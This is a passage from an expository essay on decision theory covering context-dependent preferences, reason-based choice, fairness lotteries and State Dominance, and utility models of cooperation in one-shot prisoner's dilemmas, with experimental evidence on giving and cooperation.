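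The general theory that Ruth maximises some utility function over some outcomes is empty if we can describe outcomes in as much detail as we like, because it then fits anything she does. But we can still test a particular utility function, such as one that ranks a mango above nothing and nothing above the last mango, which Ruth could refute tonight by taking the last mango.

### Hausman on context independence

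Hausman accepts that context independence is a demanding requirement. He considers someone who prefers bread to cereal for breakfast when there is butter, and cereal to bread when there is none. Counting bread with butter available as a separate alternative deals with this case, but there are others. Whether Jack prefers two scoops of ice cream to one depends on how much dinner he has eaten, whether he is on a diet, and whether the ice cream is likely to drip on his suit. Hausman concludes that for Jack's preferences to be strictly independent of context, they would have to rank complete states of the world that differ only in the number of scoops.

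Nobody has preferences that detailed. People ordinarily prefer coffee to tea, not one complete world to another, so the philosopher Johanna Thoma infers that the preferences in decision theory cannot be the mental states we call preferences in everyday life. She thinks economists should identify preferences with actual or hypothetical choices. One of her examples is a woman who drinks coffee one morning because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm.

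Hausman replies that choices are no more finely divided than mental preferences. All the woman does is drink coffee one day and tea the other, and an observer who has recorded her mornings for weeks will still be surprised when she drinks tea because of a sore throat. He treats context independence as an idealisation, false of everybody but harmless when the context relevant to a given choice doesn't vary in ways that affect the agent. To explain the woman's two mornings, we need to distinguish drinks taken when staying calm is important from drinks taken when it isn't, but we don't need to mention whether she has a sore throat.

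This is sensible advice for someone explaining a choice that has already happened. It helps less with the guest who counts fruit, because we could refine his options as far as our explanation requires and stop there. Hausman does recognise that explanations can become trivial. If all we can say about why David chose x is that he preferred it to the alternatives, we have explained nothing. He says past votes help us predict a vote between two new candidates only as evidence of which policies and personalities the voter prefers. That suggests looking at the features of options as well as the options themselves.

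### Fixing the properties in advance

Dietrich and List build a theory of choice around such features. It develops their earlier proposal, in *A reason-based theory of rational choice* (2013), that an agent's preferences depend on her motivating reasons and on how she weighs combinations of them. In the later theory, the modeller first lists the properties that might matter to the agent. Some belong to the option itself, such as being a big fruit, and some to the menu, such as including something covered in chocolate. Others relate the two, such as not being the last fruit of its kind, which Dietrich and List call "polite".

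The modeller then attributes two things to the agent. One is a function M that picks out, for each menu K, the listed properties she cares about there. The other is a fixed ranking of bundles of properties. She sees option x in menu K as the bundle

x_K = (the listed properties of x in K) ∩ M(K),

that is, as those of its listed properties that she cares about, and she chooses an option whose bundle ranks highest. The fruit itself remains the same object in every basket, and only her view of it changes.

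Dietrich and List give the example of a guest called Polite Pauline, who avoids taking the last fruit of its kind and otherwise wants the biggest. Suppose we have watched her choose from three baskets, and the properties on our list are big, small and polite.

| Basket | What she takes | Ranking this reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Two small apples, one big banana | An apple | {small, polite} above {big} |
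| Two small apples, two big bananas | A banana | {big, polite} above {small, polite} |
| One small apple, one big banana | The banana | {big} above {small} |

In the third basket both fruits are the last of their kind, so taking either is equally impolite and she chooses by size. The next basket has two small mangoes and one big papaya, fruits we have not seen her choose before. We can't predict her choice from a ranking of apples and bananas. But each mango is {small, polite} and the papaya is {big}, as in the first basket, so we predict that she will take a mango.

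If she takes the papaya, the explanation is wrong. Some evidence would count even against the broader claim that these properties explain her choices in some way. If a basket holds two small apples and two small pears, and she only ever finds the apples acceptable, the two kinds of fruit have the same listed properties, so no ranking of bundles built from big, small and polite can account for her choices. The number of fruits in the basket is not on the list, so we can't defend the theory afterwards by appealing to whether that number is prime.

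A defender could still add "papaya" to the list when the prediction fails. Dietrich and List admit this and say it is normal in science. When Mercury's orbit differed from the one Newton's theory predicted, the mathematician Urbain Le Verrier proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain the difference. They argue that classical choice theory also depends on an assumption of this kind, because someone has to decide what counts as one option before any choice can be inconsistent. If the list included a separate property for every pairing of an option with a menu, their own theory would be as empty as the classical one. They recommend listing only properties that could plausibly make a psychological difference, much as a statistician chooses which variables to put in a regression.

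It is a good answer to the charge that no choice could count against the theory, though the content comes from the list and not from the idea of maximising. The list must also be complete enough. Another of Dietrich and List's guests, Weak-willed William, chooses as Pauline does until he smells chocolate, which makes him forget his manners. No basket in the table contained chocolate, so our three observations fit William as well as Pauline. If the next basket holds two small chocolate-covered pears and one big mango, Pauline will take a pear and William will take the mango. Dietrich and List therefore distinguish cautious predictions from courageous ones. A cautious predictor makes predictions only for menus that offer the same bundles of listed properties as some menu already observed, so once "contains chocolate" is on the list, he makes none here. A courageous predictor assumes that what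 has not affected the guest's motives so far will not start to, and he predicts a pear.

Pauline always chooses a polite option when she has one, but the theory doesn't require that. Another guest might rank {big} above {small, polite}. She would take the last big mango rather than one of several small apples, but would still prefer a big fruit that isn't the last. This guest weighs politeness against size, and we can find out from her choices how much fruit she will give up to be polite.

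However, we may not be able to tell from choices alone what kind of person we are dealing with. Pauline cares about the same things in every basket, including how a fruit relates to the rest, while William's concerns change with the basket. Dietrich and List associate Pauline's pattern with sophisticated choice and changes of motive like William's with bounded rationality, the limited rationality of people swayed by moods and framing. But they prove that for every agent whose concerns shift from menu to menu, there is another who makes the same choices with constant concerns. William's double would always hold that manners don't matter when chocolate is available. To tell the two apart, Dietrich and List would turn to other evidence, such as what the guests say about their reasons.

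Sen drew a similar conclusion from his example. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), he called the idea of purely internal consistency "essentially confused", because nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to objectives, values or norms. Bhattacharyya and colleagues think his point still holds after their own repair. Ruth satisfies condition α once they split the options correctly, but they had to know why she left the mango to decide where to split them.

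## The parent with one treat and two children

Ruth has one ice cream and two children, Ann and Ben, who want it equally and can't share it. She is indifferent between giving it to Ann and giving it to Ben, but she would rather toss a coin than simply hand it to either of them. Many parents would do the same, yet no utility function over who gets the ice cream can represent this preference.

Let nobody's getting the ice cream have utility 0 and Ann's getting it have utility 1. Since Ruth is indifferent, Ben's getting it also has utility 1. The toss is then worth

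0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1,

which is no more than handing it over. When Ruth refused a 60% chance of doubling everything she valued, we could explain her caution by making her utility the square root of v. That doesn't work here, because the two outcomes stay equal on any scale, and an average of two equal numbers is the same number. Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Counterfactual Desirability*, point out that Lara Buchak's theory, a rival to expected utility that allows for aversion to risk, doesn't help either, since it never values a gamble above all of its prizes.

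The axiom Ruth breaks is independence, which lets us mix two equally good options with the same third option and keep them equally good. Write A for Ann's getting the ice cream and B for Ben's. Since A ∼ B, mixing each of them half and half with B should give

½A + ½B ∼ ½B + ½B.

The left side is the toss and the right side is Ben's getting it for certain. Ruth prefers the left.

She also breaks a principle that looks even harder to deny. Her options are these:

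| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Hand it to Ann | Ann gets it | Ann gets it |
| Hand it to Ben | Ben gets it | Ben gets it |
| Toss | Ann gets it | Ben gets it |

However the coin lands, the three options lead to results that Ruth considers equally good. She should then be indifferent between the options, according to a principle called State Dominance. Suppose the ice cream melts a little while she looks for a coin. If she still prefers to toss, she is choosing an option with a slightly worse result whether the coin lands heads or tails.

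### Diamond's objection to Harsanyi

The economist Peter Diamond used an example like this against Harsanyi in 1967. Harsanyi's formula adds up each person's expected utility. If a good is worth 1 to each of two people, the total is 1 whether one of them gets it for certain or each has a half chance. So by Harsanyi's formula, tossing a coin is no better than picking someone. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives both people a chance. If he was right, we should reject Harsanyi's assumption that the ranking of what is good overall obeys the axioms of expected utility.

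Samuelson had defended independence in 1952 by pointing out that a coin can't land both heads and tails. If it lands heads, the tails outcome never happens, so it shouldn't "contaminate" our comparison of the heads outcomes. The philosopher John Broome has likewise asked how something that never happens could affect the value of something that does.

Bradley and Stefánsson reply with the case of a hospital that has one kidney and two patients with equal needs and equal rights to it. One patient gets the kidney and the other dies. They think most of us would find this less bad if we learned that a fair lottery had decided who got the kidney, because the patient who died had at least had a chance. That means he would have lived if the draw had gone differently, so what could have happened does seem to affect how we judge what actually happened.

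In a later paper, *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, Bradley and Stefánsson explain this by suggesting that chances have diminishing marginal value, so a 50% chance of a good is worth more than half as much as the good itself. Suppose that a chance x of the ice cream is worth √x to a child. Giving it to Ann is worth 1 to her and 0 to the other child, a total of 1. Tossing a coin is worth about 0.71 to each child, a total of about 1.41. We are still adding up benefits to the children, as Harsanyi did, but a chance now counts as a benefit in its own right.

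### The second toss

Ruth tosses the coin, and it lands heads, so Ann wins. Ben objects that a minute ago his mother preferred tossing a coin to giving Ann the ice cream, and she can still do either, so she ought to toss again. If she agrees and Ben wins, Ann can make the same argument, and the tossing could go on until the ice cream melts. Machina (1989) discusses this puzzle in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*.

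Ben is relying on a principle that decision theorists call consequentialism, though the word means something else in ethics. Under this principle, what one should choose at any moment depends only on what can still happen. If Ruth rejects it, she can say that the first toss matters even though it is over.

Bradley and Stefánsson give two reasons for the parent to refuse Ben a second toss. The first is that tossing again whenever Ann wins would be unfair, because Ann would get the ice cream only after two heads in a row, which gives her a 1/4 chance and Ben a 3/4 chance. The second, which they take from the philosopher Nissan-Rozen, is that the ice cream became Ann's when the coin landed, so Ben no longer has a claim to it.

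The appeal to overall chances doesn't cover every case. If Ruth had decided to grant one extra toss to whichever child lost, each child's overall chance would still be 1/2, so on that account the extra toss would be pointless but not unfair. But if Ann already owns the ice cream, the extra toss would also wrong her, unless both children knew from the start that the first toss wasn't final.

A harder case has three children. Ruth can give the ice cream to a cousin, Rob, who is standing beside her, or toss a coin between Ann and Ben, who are across the park. The ice cream will melt slightly on the way to either of them, but she prefers the toss because it spreads the chances more evenly. Suppose Ann wins. Ruth can now give Ann a slightly melted ice cream or Rob a perfect one, and if she considers only what can still happen, she should give it to Rob. A parent who foresaw this would give Rob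 the ice cream without tossing the coin.

Bradley and Stefánsson think Ruth should toss the coin and keep to the result. Ann and Ben each gained something by having a chance, and she would destroy that benefit if she ignored the coin. If we describe outcomes only by who gets how much ice cream, she violates consequentialism, because her reason for choosing Ann lies in the past. If we include in each outcome the chances that the children had, she satisfies consequentialism and, at least formally, State Dominance.

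### Broome's repair

Broome saves the axioms by describing the outcomes more fully, as Sen did with the mango. "Ann gets it after a fair draw" and "Ann gets it by favour" are different outcomes, and the same goes for Ben. Suppose each outcome by favour has utility 1, as before, and each outcome after a fair draw has utility 1.2. The toss is then worth 1.2, the average of its two possible outcomes, which is more than the 1 from simply handing the ice cream to either child. Ruth can also refuse Ben a second toss, because giving Ann the ice cream now respects the result of a fair draw that another toss would override.

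Schwarz gives a general reason for this kind of repair in *Separability*. If how much someone wants one feature of an outcome depends on the others, so that we can't just add up separate values, our list of features may have left out something she cares about. Here we left out how the child came to get the ice cream.

As with the guest who counted fruit, we need some limit on splitting outcomes. Suppose Ruth's brother has the same problem with his own children and prefers tossing a silver coin to tossing a copper one. Both tosses give each child a half chance, so he breaks the axioms unless "gets it after a silver toss" counts as a separate outcome.

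Broome's rule is that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in some respect that could make it rational to prefer one to the other. He calls such a respect a justifier (Filipović 2024, *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*). Another version of his rule lets us split outcomes as finely as we like but requires the agent to be indifferent between any two that don't differ in a justifier. On either version, Ruth can rationally prefer one outcome to another because it is fairer, but her brother can't rationally prefer one because of the coin's metal unless he has some reason to care about the metal.

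To apply the rule, we have to judge that it is reasonable to care about fairness and unreasonable to care about silver. We can't get this judgment from the axioms, which were supposed to leave people free to want anything, as Hume did. Broome saw this conflict and thought it counted against Hume. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, quotes Broome's remark that a follower of Hume can't let rationality "deny a person the right to prefer anything to anything else", so long as her preferences are consistent. Broome concluded that a follower of Hume must either give up Hume's view or accept that rationality puts no limits on the preferences we act on.

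The rule also doesn't settle Diamond's disagreement with Harsanyi. A utilitarian who thinks that tossing a coin benefits nobody can say that fairness is no better a reason than silver, and that Ruth's preference is irrational. We have to decide whether fairness matters before we can tell whether she has broken an axiom.

Other cases are harder to judge. In Broome's own example, Maurice prefers staying home to visiting Rome and visiting Rome to mountaineering, but he would go mountaineering rather than stay home, because turning the mountains down would be cowardly. Broome ties justifiers to what makes an outcome better or worse, and cowardice seems to qualify. Filipović changes the story so that Maurice would merely feel silly turning down the mountains and then watching a documentary about them. Whether feeling silly is a justifier depends on whether it makes staying home worse. Filipović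 argues that we can't settle that without already knowing whether Maurice may rationally treat staying home instead of visiting Rome as different from staying home instead of mountaineering.

The philosopher Dreier tried to avoid such judgements by looking at the agent's other preferences, including preferences between options that nobody could offer her. We might ask Ruth whether she would rather Ann got the ice cream after a fair draw than through favouritism. If she says yes, she draws the distinction herself and we can use it, whatever we think of fairness. Mamou objects that an agent can give the right answer for the wrong reason, or fail the test because a different pair of options would reveal what she cares about. Testing every pair would require her to consider a great many imaginary choices before we could call her rational. Mamou thinks decision theory takes for granted a description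 that includes whatever matters to the agent, so it cannot determine which descriptions are legitimate.

### Draws that never take place

Dreier's question is also odd because Ruth could never act on her answer. She can't hold a fair draw and also decide that Ann will win it. Savage's theory requires many preferences like this, because the agent has to rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states, even those nobody could carry out.

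With two states (heads and tails) and four outcomes (Ann or Ben, after a fair draw or by favour), there are 4 × 4 = 16 ways to assign an outcome to each state. Ruth could carry out only four of them, because the other twelve are self-contradictory. She could hand the ice cream to Ann, hand it to Ben, toss a coin with heads for Ann, or toss a coin with heads for Ben.

One of the twelve assignments gives "Ann gets it after a fair draw" on both heads and tails. Ann gets the ice cream however the coin lands, so no draw takes place. Ruth must still rank this assignment. Its expected utility is 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.2, so she must be indifferent between it and a real toss. She may well object that a draw Ann is certain to win is just favouritism, and value it at 1. But then she prefers the real toss to an option whose outcomes, as described, are just as good whether the coin lands heads or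 tails. This again violates State Dominance, which redescription was meant to prevent.

Savage can't drop the assignment, because he compares two outcomes by comparing an act that yields the first in every state with an act that yields the second in every state. We also can't describe the outcomes less fully, because in his theory an outcome must include everything that matters to the agent. If she cares about what would have happened in other states, as Ruth does, a full description of one outcome restricts what can happen in those states.

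Broome (1990) gives a milder example in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, in which a gamble yields fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads. Coins don't control the weather, but we can imagine one that did and ask how much we would like to toss it. It is much less clear what Ruth should imagine when we ask her about a fair draw that doesn't take place.

One reply is that these preferences are harmless idealisations, since people have many preferences they can't act on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that preferences between the outcomes of a lottery are real even though nobody can choose between them. Ruth can likewise be glad that Ann won the ice cream fairly and didn't get it as a favour. This is a good defence of ranking outcomes, but Savage also needs Ruth to rank acts such as "Ann after a fair draw on heads, Ann by favour on tails".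 Being able to compare the two outcomes doesn't make that act any easier to imagine.

The reply is more convincing if we can give Ruth's utilities a meaning without using the impossible acts. Suppose the ice-cream van may drive off while she looks for a coin, leaving nobody with anything. If a fair draw is worth 1.2, she should be indifferent between handing Ann an ice cream now and taking a 5/6 chance of being able to hold the toss, since 5/6 × 1.2 = 1. She could really face that choice, and her indifference would show that she will accept a risk of up to one in six of losing the ice cream for the sake of a fair draw. So the impossible acts look fairly harmless in Ruth's case. They remain a problem for Savage's theorem, whose proof uses the full set of acts, and some theorists prefer Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, which doesn't need them.

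The figure of 1.2 doesn't show what Ruth values about the toss. She may think that each child is better off for having had a chance, or she may simply not want to favour one of them. To find out, we could take away her coin and suggest that she give the ice cream to Ann if the thousandth digit of π, which she doesn't know, is even, and to Ben if it is odd. The digit is already fixed, so one of the children has no objective chance, but Ruth isn't favouring anyone. If she likes this method as much as a coin, and would use it even if the children would never learn how she chose, she values impartiality for its own sake. A utility function can include that value, but only if the outcomes specify how she chose as well as which child got the ice cream.

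## A single prisoner's dilemma between people who value cooperating

Ruth and her neighbour sit in separate rooms. Each has one button for cooperating and another for defecting, and presses one without knowing what the other has done. They will never play again and nobody else will hear how they chose, so a reputation for cooperating, which matters in David Gauthier's theory of rational agreement, is worth nothing here. An experimenter pays them these sums in dollars, with Ruth's first:

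| | Neighbour cooperates | Neighbour defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Ruth defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Ruth wants only money, she defects. Defecting earns her $2 more than cooperating if her neighbour cooperates, and $1 more if he defects. He can reason the same way, so they get $1 each when they could have had $3 each by cooperating. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

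But Ruth says she values cooperating. A theorist can include that in her utility function in several ways, which lead to different predictions about which button she will press. We can keep the arithmetic simple by counting each dollar as one unit of utility to her, then adding the utility she gets from anything else she cares about.

### Caring about the neighbour's money

Perhaps Ruth cares how much her neighbour gets, and her utility is her own dollars plus *a* times his. If he defects, cooperating is worth 0 + 5*a* to her and defecting is worth 1 + *a*, so she cooperates if *a* is above 1/4. If he cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3*a* and defecting is worth 5, so she cooperates only if *a* is above 2/3.

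With a weight of 1/2, she therefore cooperates with a defector and defects against a cooperator. She does this even though she values cooperating, because cooperating with a defector costs her $1 and brings him $4, while cooperating with a cooperator costs her $2 and brings him only $3. If both players have this weight, mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium (a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only their own). If each player presses one button for certain, the only equilibria are those in which one cooperates and the other defects.

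Suppose she thinks he will cooperate with probability q. Cooperating then costs her 1 + q dollars on average and brings him 4 − q, so she cooperates if

a > (1 + q) / (4 − q).

The right-hand side rises with q, so the more she trusts him, the more altruistic she has to be to cooperate.

Jamison (2011), in *Games with Synergistic Preferences*, argues that an altruist who is glad when the other player is happy should care about his utility and not just his payoff. His utility may in turn depend on hers. If Ruth puts weight a on his utility and he puts weight d on hers, solving the two equations gives her a utility of

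(her dollars + a × his dollars) / (1 − ad).

The divisor is the same for every outcome, so her choices don't change as long as ad is below 1. In Jamison's example of what happens above that limit, two players each have a payoff of 1 and put weight 2 on the other's utility. Each becomes happier on thinking about how happy the other is, and this never levels off. Solving the equations gives them both a utility of −1, which makes no sense when each is made happier by the other's happiness.

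More altruism doesn't always help either. Tilley (1999), in *Prisoners' Dilemmas and Reciprocal Altruists*, shows that two people who want only to maximise their combined winnings can't face a prisoner's dilemma, because they rank all the outcomes alike. But suppose each puts a weight of 0.45 on their own money and 0.55 on the other's. Each can keep $20 or give it to the other. If only one gives, the giver has nothing and the keeper has $40. If both give, each ends up with $19. If the other keeps, giving is worth 0.55 × 40 = 22 and keeping is worth 20. If the other gives, giving is worth 19 and keeping is worth 0.45 × 40 = 18. Because they care slightly too much about each other, both give, although both would have preferred the outcome in which both kept their money.

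### Caring about cooperation

Ruth might instead value mutual cooperation itself, regardless of how much money he gets. We can represent this by adding a bonus b to her utility when both press the cooperate button. Mutual cooperation is then worth 3 + b to her, so if b is above 2, she cooperates when he does. If he defects, she can't get the bonus, so she defects too, however large b is. If both players have a bonus above 2, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria.

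Which of the two they reach depends on trust. With probability q that he cooperates, cooperating is worth q(3 + b) to her and defecting is worth 1 + 4q, so she cooperates if

q > 1 / (b − 1).

With a bonus of 3, she prefers to cooperate only if she thinks he is more likely than not to cooperate. With a bonus of 5, she is indifferent between cooperating and defecting if she thinks there is a 25% chance he will cooperate.

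She might also value her own act of cooperating, and get a bonus c for it whatever he does. Jamison mentions models in which contributing to a public good earns a lump sum for "doing the right thing". With this bonus, Ruth cooperates with a defector if c is above 1 and with a cooperator if c is above 2. A bonus of 1.5 gives the same odd pattern as moderate altruism, because defecting gains her more money against a cooperator than against a defector. If c is above 2, she cooperates whatever he does, even if she knows that he has defected.

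The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri proposed a utility function for people who follow norms. A norm here is a rule that a person follows provided she expects others to follow it and thinks they expect the same of her. In a simple version, breaking the norm lowers her utility by k times the loss she causes, where k measures how sensitive she is to the norm. If Ruth defects while the other player cooperates, he gets nothing instead of $3, so her utility is 5 − 3k. Cooperating would give her 3, so she cooperates if k is above 2/3. If the other player defects, her condition for following the norm isn't met, and she defects without penalty.

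Against a known cooperator, she acts like an altruist with weight a equal to k. When she is unsure whether the other player will cooperate, she cooperates if k is above (1 + q)/(3q). This threshold falls as q rises, so trust makes cooperating easier for her, though it made cooperating harder for the altruist.

| What Ruth cares about | Cooperates with a cooperator if | Cooperates with a defector if |
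|---|---|---|
| Her neighbour's money, weight a | a > 2/3 | a > 1/4 |
| Both of them cooperating, bonus b | b > 2 | never |
| Her own cooperating, bonus c | c > 2 | c > 1 |
| A shared norm, sensitivity k | k > 2/3 | never |

We can tell these motives apart by changing the game. Suppose Ruth learns that the experimenter will secretly keep whatever her neighbour wins. The altruist now has no reason to cooperate, and the norm-follower faces no penalty for defecting, because defecting causes the neighbour no loss. Someone with a large enough bonus, b or c, still cooperates. Or suppose Ruth knows her neighbour will cooperate and is offered $4 to leave before the game starts. With b = 3, playing is worth 6 to her, so she stays. With k = 1, she loses value by breaking the norm but gains none by following it, so cooperating is worth 3, defecting is worth 2, and she takes the $4.

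The altruist doesn't value cooperation itself, only the money it gets to her neighbour. The norm-follower doesn't either, since she would undercut other shopkeepers if that were the norm. The people with bonuses do value cooperation, but in different senses. The person with bonus c values doing her part, and she gets all of that value even when the other player cheats her. The person with bonus b values both players cooperating, which is closer to Ruth's wish to build the boat with her neighbour rather than alone.

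### Cooperating without a taste for it

Roemer (2015), in *How we cooperate … perhaps*, thinks that none of these additions is needed. Cooperating means working together for some end, which people can do without caring about each other. Two people may build a house together because neither could build one alone. In his account, cooperators have ordinary self-interested preferences, but each chooses the action he or she would most like everyone to take. Roemer calls this Kantian optimisation. Ruth prefers $3 each to $1 each, so she cooperates.

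Pure cooperation isn't always best under his rule. Suppose a lone defector got $8 instead of $5. If each player independently cooperates with probability p, each can expect 1 + 6p − 4p² dollars, which is highest at p = 3/4. Ruth would then want each of them to defect with probability 1/4.

On this view, Ruth's utility function may contain only money, so the value she places on cooperation doesn't appear in it. Sen's notion of commitment and theories of team reasoning also depart from the assumption that a player simply picks the best reply for herself. But Roemer has to explain why Ruth should ask what she would like both herself and her neighbour to do when she controls only one button. If she cares only about money, she is better off defecting whatever her neighbour does. Roemer's answer would be more convincing if she also valued being someone who acts on such reasons, but then a utility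 function containing only money would leave out something she cares about.

### Weights that respond to the other player

The simple altruist was kinder to defectors than to cooperators. Segal and Sobel (1999), in *Tit for Tat*, allow the weight on the other player's payoff to depend on what he does. They start from Ruth's preferences over her own strategies, including mixed strategies such as "cooperate with probability 1/2", given the strategy her neighbour is playing. Call his strategy s. They make four main assumptions:

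- Her preferences over her own strategies are continuous.
- They also satisfy independence.
- Each player's selfish preferences, which concern only what that player gets, satisfy the axioms of expected utility.
- If two of Ruth's strategies give her neighbour the same selfish utility, she prefers the one that gives her more.

It follows that we can represent her preferences over strategies by

u(Ruth) + a(s) × u(neighbour),

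where both utilities are selfish and the weight a(s) may change with s. The proof uses Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem, with Ruth's ranking of her own strategies in place of the ranking of what is good overall.

A weight can be negative, in which case she will give up money to hurt him. Segal and Sobel also suppose that she ranks his strategies by how nice they are to her. With some further axioms, including that she repays kindness with kindness, they prove that her weight is higher for one strategy than for another exactly when the first is nicer. (The result requires his behaviour to get steadily nicer, or steadily less nice, as he shifts probability from one strategy to the other.) One measure of a strategy's niceness is the most she could get against it. This is $5 if he cooperates and $1 if he defects, so cooperating is nicer. If her weight is 0.8 against a cooperator and 0 against a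 defector, she cooperates when he cooperates and defects when he defects.

We can't work out the exact weight from Ruth's choices in this game. Because she has only two buttons, cooperating with a cooperator shows only that the weight is above 2/3, and a bonus b or c above 2 would explain the same choice. To tell reciprocity from valuing the act, we could add a third button that pays both players exactly what cooperating pays them, but which Ruth doesn't regard as cooperating. The axioms require her to be indifferent between this button and cooperating, but she won't be if she values cooperating for its own sake. So Segal and Sobel's theorem covers people who reward cooperation in others, but not people who value their own cooperation apart from what either player gets.

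### Were they ever in a prisoner's dilemma?

All these agents play for the same money, but many of them are not in a prisoner's dilemma. Tilley defines a prisoner's dilemma by the players' utilities, not their dollars. If Ruth's bonus c is 3, cooperating is her best choice whatever her neighbour does, so she faces no dilemma.

The game theorist Ken Binmore is known for making this argument against people who claim that cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma is rational. If the payoffs already include everything that matters to the players, then a player who prefers to cooperate has different payoffs from the ones in the table, and so isn't in a prisoner's dilemma. This is especially clear if we assign utilities based on choices, because then a utility function that ranks defecting higher whatever the other player does just describes someone who will defect.

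The obvious objection is that this doesn't explain why people cooperate when defecting has a higher payoff, because we could say "they weren't in a prisoner's dilemma" about anyone who cooperates, for any reason. Jamison makes the related complaint that game theorists take the players' final preferences as given and rarely ask how those preferences arise from the payoffs they face.

I think Binmore's point and the reply are both correct. His argument rules out one kind of theory, which says that a player can rank defecting higher, all things considered, and still be choosing what she prefers when she cooperates, but it doesn't explain cooperation. To explain why Ruth cooperates, we have to identify which possible utility function is hers and find evidence for it in some other situation.

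Hodgson (2025), in *Altruism and morality*, criticises economists who try to explain cooperation by utility maximisation. He objects that no behaviour could refute the assumption that people maximise utility, which is the problem we met with the guest who counts fruit. He accepts that an unfalsifiable assumption can be useful in science, but says that any successful predictions come from what economists add to it. Setting the bonus b to 3 is such an addition, and Ruth's choices could refute that value.

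Hodgson also argues that utility maximisation is incompatible with altruism. An altruist is willing to risk being worse off, and Hodgson counts a loss of utility as being worse off. A utility maximiser never willingly accepts such a loss. If she helps others because it gives her a "warm glow", she is still serving herself. This argument works against economists who treat utility as satisfaction, but it fails if utility only represents Ruth's ranking, which can put her neighbour's good above her own. Hodgson would reply that this makes the theory empty, which repeats his earlier objection.

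His strongest argument is that policymakers need to know people's motives, because two utility functions may fit the same choices but predict different responses to a new rule. Suppose a village wants more volunteers to repair boats. Telling people how badly the owners need help may bring in altruists, but someone with bonus b wants to hear that others have already signed up.

### Binmore's own explanation

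In *Why do people cooperate?*, Binmore (2006) says a fitted utility function should be judged by whether it predicts what people do in new situations. He thinks theories based on concern for others have had no genuine success at this. He accepts that most people will make small sacrifices for strangers, but denies that this willingness accounts for much of the cooperation in experiments.

According to Binmore, somewhat more than half of subjects cooperate the first time they play a prisoner's dilemma. He suggests that the game reminds them of everyday life, where people meet repeatedly and can punish cheats, so they follow the norm that works there. When the anthropologist Jean Ensminger ran a game about contributing to a common fund among the Orma, a people in East Africa, her assistants at once called it the "harambee" game, after the village collections for projects such as schools. Unlike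 a real harambee, her game had no penalties for refusing to give.

If people are following habits from another game, they should stop as they learn about this one. Binmore cites two surveys of games about paying for public goods, in which 90% of subjects ended up contributing nothing. He concludes that it isn't useful to model beginners as maximising anything. This makes it very hard to infer from one cooperative choice that a person values cooperation. But we would also expect contributions to fall among people with bonus b, because they cooperate until they meet enough defectors and then stop, with no change in what they value.

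### Do altruistic choices fit a utility function?

Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, tested whether people who give money away do so consistently. They gave 176 economics students a series of decisions about dividing tokens with an anonymous stranger. In one decision, a student had 60 tokens, each worth one point to her if she kept it or two points to the stranger if she passed it on. In another, each token was worth two points to her or one to the stranger. Each point was worth 10 cents. Most students made eight decisions and the last group made eleven. The experimenters then chose one of each student's decisions at random and carried it out.

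Andreoni and Miller varied the price of giving, which let them test whether the students' choices satisfied the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP). A student violates GARP if, for example, she chooses division A when she could have had B, and on another occasion chooses B when she could have had A with money left over. Choices satisfy GARP exactly when they could have come from some utility function over the two people's payoffs in which more money for either person never makes an outcome worse.

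Only 18 of the 176 students violated any of the revealed-preference axioms that Andreoni and Miller checked, and only three violated them seriously. Students choosing at random would have been unlikely to do this well. When Andreoni and Miller simulated people who chose at random, 78% of them broke the axioms over eight decisions and 95% over eleven. The students also gave more when tokens were worth more to the stranger. On average they passed on 19.4 of their 60 tokens when a token was worth twice as much to the stranger as to them, and 12.7 when it was worth half as much.

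The students' utility functions differed widely. About 23% of the students kept everything, 14% always gave themselves and the stranger the same amount, and 6% gave every token to whoever got more points from it. The rest were close to one of these three types. In a separate task, 34 students could reduce both their own payment and the stranger's. Eight did so at least once, mostly when the stranger was due to get more than they were, so their utility didn't always rise with the stranger's payoff.

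Kariv and Markovits (2005), in *Individual Preferences for Giving*, report a later test with a similar result. They used a graphical version of the task to collect many choices from each subject and found that standard demand theory accounted for those choices very well. Their subjects also ranged from perfectly selfish to utilitarian.

In Ruth's game, someone who gives tokens to whoever gets most from them would always cooperate, because she maximises the total payoff (a weight a of 1). Someone who always divides equally acts as if her utility were the smaller of the two payoffs. Mutual cooperation is then worth 3 to her, mutual defection 1, and any other outcome 0. If these numbers also describe how she ranks gambles, she cooperates when she thinks there is more than a 1/4 chance that her neighbour will. Her choices look like those of someone who values cooperating together, even though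 she only wants equality.

Andreoni and Miller made a similar calculation for one of their earlier experiments, in which subjects played 200 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with randomly assigned partners. They predicted from the preferences they had estimated that 6% to 22% of choices would be cooperative, and the actual average was 20%. This is some evidence against Binmore's claim that such predictions never succeed, though the predicted range is wide and an average over 200 rounds doesn't show whether cooperation was dying out.

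The students' choices show that people can be as consistent in giving money away as they are in shopping. But the stranger had no decision to make, so the students had nobody to cooperate with, and their choices can't show that anyone values cooperation. Andreoni and Miller think that in other games people probably care about more than how the money is finally divided.

### When the other player's move is unknown

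Another experiment, which Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky reported in *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), is harder to fit to any of these utility functions. As Nasu and Maruyama describe it in *Modeling the Disjunction Effect within Classical Probability* (2026), participants played a series of prisoner's dilemmas and were told that they would face a different student each time. In some games they learned that the other student had defected, in some they learned that the other student had cooperated, and in the rest they learned nothing about the other student's move.

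| What the participant knew | Defected | Cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| The other student defected | 97% | 3% |
| The other student cooperated | 84% | 16% |
| Nothing | 63% | 37% |

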